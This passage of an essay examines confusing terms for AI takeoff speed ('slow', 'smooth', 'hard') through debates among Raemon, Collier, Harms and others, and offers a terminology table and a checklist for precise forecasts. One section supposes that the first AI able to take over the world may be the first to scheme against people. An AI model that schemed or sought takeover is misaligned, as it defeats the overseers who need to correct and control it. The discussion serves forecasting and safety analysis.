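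Raemon's post produced a similar exchange. Its title calls a smooth takeoff "maybe even faster" because it might finish earlier. Several commenters objected that a fast curve is a steep one, whenever it starts. One said that flying from Los Angeles to New York on Friday is faster than driving there on Monday, even though the driver arrives first. Raemon replied that most people ask how soon AI will arrive, so they naturally take "fast" to mean "soon". The commenter still preferred his own meaning but agreed the terminology was probably bad.

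In a discussion under *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people used "takeoff" for different quantities. One person meant a rise in capability around human level, while another was using Christiano's test, which measures economic output. After the clarification, the first said that capability was more important for judging how hard alignment would be, and wondered if there was a separate term for it. But someone else couldn't see how a slow takeoff was possible without economic consequences. Changing terms won't settle that disagreement, because it is about how quickly firms adopt AI.

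### Collier and Harms on having more than one shot

A 2025 exchange about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* combined the usual confusion with another one. In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier argued that the book depends on a fast takeoff, which she defined as rapid and sharp progress from subhuman to superhuman AI. She wrote that if progress is continuous, whether slow or relatively fast, people will have more than one shot at aligning superintelligence. Max Harms replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that she seemed to treat "continuous" as meaning slow and gradual. His counterexample was the scenario *AI 2027*, which extends fairly predictable trends and ends up with an intelligence explosion.

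His objection is only partly fair, since Collier allows for progress that is both continuous and fairly fast. But her definition of fast takeoff requires both speed and sharpness, and predictable progress so far is evidence against only the sharpness. In her reply to Harms, she said she had tried in earlier drafts to distinguish an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and a radical discontinuity. She had then chosen the most extreme formulation, which she now agreed was inaccurate. She still thought the book's story required a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems.

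They also meant different things by "shot". Collier counts work on weaker but similar systems as earlier shots. Harms counts only attempts to align a system that could take over the world, because people can't recover from failing at that. He compares it to deflecting an asteroid discovered late. Engineers would know a lot from earlier space missions but would still have only one chance.

Harms agrees that studying weaker systems helps. The remaining question is whether the lessons will still hold for the first system that could take over. A weaker system may have no reason to scheme, because it would gain nothing by it, so the first truly dangerous system might also be the first to put much effort into scheming. Harms finds it hard to say whether that system will closely resemble current models, and knowing how smooth AI progress is or how many months it takes would not answer this.

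### What to say instead of "slow"

Raemon suggested calling a takeoff smooth or sharp, or else soft or hard. He had tried to write the same post three years earlier, but never published it because he couldn't decide which pair to recommend. "Soft" and "hard" have a longer history, and "sharp" is easier to mishear as "short" than "hard" is. He would also have accepted "continuous" and "discontinuous", but doubted that people would keep using such long words.

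A commenter objected that "smooth", "soft" and "gradual" still suggest that ordinary people would have time to see what was happening and exert control. He proposed "external" for a takeoff that runs through the wider economy and "internal" for one inside a group of AI systems. Raemon replied that using these terms commits the speaker to a particular mechanism. He thought a term's connotations could be imperfect if they weren't actively misleading, but he thought those of "slow" were.

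Another commenter cared most about how long takeoff would last, which "smooth" doesn't specify. Raemon first thought people could cover this by also saying whether timelines were long or short. The commenter gave a counterexample in which superintelligence takes 10^34 operations to train and the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10^33, about a third as many. Developers might need decades to get enough compute for transformative AI, then train superintelligence a year later. Timelines would be long and progress would be smooth, but takeoff would last a year.

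| Terms | What they make clear | What they leave vague |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth or sharp | whether there are jumps | duration, and what counts as a jump |
| Soft or hard | that the speaker isn't talking about a date | whether it means shape, duration or one project's lead |
| Continuous or discontinuous | whether there are jumps | duration, and whether a very steep rise counts |
| Predictable or unpredictable | whether people can see the next step coming | duration, and who is doing the predicting |
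| Long or short | duration, roughly | shape, and easily confused with timelines |
| Rapid or gradual, with soon or late | that the steepness and the start date are separate | how many months "rapid" means |
| "Months-long" | duration, within a factor of about ten | shape, start and end |
| Two milestones with dates | start, end and duration | shape |

(Smooth progress can still be unpredictable, for example if many small innovations arrive at an irregular rate. The paired terms come from a later comment on Raemon's post.)

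Every pair of opposites also needs a cutoff. As one commenter noted, some people call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than ten years, and others if it lasts more than six months. Naming the unit, as in "months-long takeoff", mostly avoids this problem, and it's short enough that it's probably the best choice for a headline or a conversation. But it leaves the starting point unspecified, and a takeoff that lasts months from automated AI research is a different prediction from one that lasts months from AGI.

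It's better to state milestones in any claim a government might act on. One commenter wants to know the time between "wakeup", when AI first becomes capable enough to alarm senior officials, and the first group of AI systems that could take over the world if they wanted to. This period matters because governments might take unprecedented action during it. But its length depends on who is in office as well as on AI, and it may never end, since some people think even superintelligent AI couldn't take over.

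Davidson's forecasts in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* are a better example to follow, because he defines the start and end of takeoff by what AI can do and gives probabilities for several durations. He puts the probability of a takeoff lasting less than three months at about 10 percent, and marks that estimate as especially uncertain.

Milestones still leave out the shape. "Smooth" is useful for that, provided the speaker adds how large a step would count as a jump.

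### A checklist and three rewritten sentences

1. Name the quantity that rises, such as a capability score, world output or the share of research AI can do. Specify whether the claim is about its level or its rate of growth.
2. Say whether it rises relative to calendar time or to inputs such as computation and research effort.
3. Give the milestones at which takeoff starts and ends, and the expected date of the first.
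4. Estimate the number of months between them, with a range.
5. State how large a step would count as a jump, and how often someone will measure.
6. When comparing two takeoffs, say what is the same in both, for example the date of superintelligence or the level of AI today.
7. Describe something that people would observe before the end if the claim were wrong.

Few claims need all seven. The dates and numbers in the following rewrites are examples of what a speaker might mean, not forecasts.

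The claim "Takeoff will be slow, so governments will have time to respond" can be restated in two ways, depending on what "slow" means. Someone who means a long takeoff could write, "I think it will take at least four years to get from AI that can do all AI research to superintelligence, and my government can pass a law in two." Someone who means a smooth one could write, "No new model will be more than three months ahead of the trend in capability scores, but I don't know how many months takeoff will last." The second version gives no reason to think governments will have time to respond.

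Christiano's claim that slow takeoff means faster progress can be restated with dates. If superintelligence arrives in 2040 either way, AI will do more of the world's work in 2036 if it improves gradually than if it improves mostly in the final year. Yudkowsky could accept that and add that he expects superintelligence well before 2040 if AI improves abruptly. They could then discuss when superintelligence will arrive.

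A defensible version of "Slow takeoff has won the debate" is "Between the start of 2025 and June 2026, no record on the Epoch Capabilities Index was as much as two months ahead of the trend, but AI wasn't yet doing most AI research." Someone who expects a sudden change only after AI takes over that research can agree with all of it.
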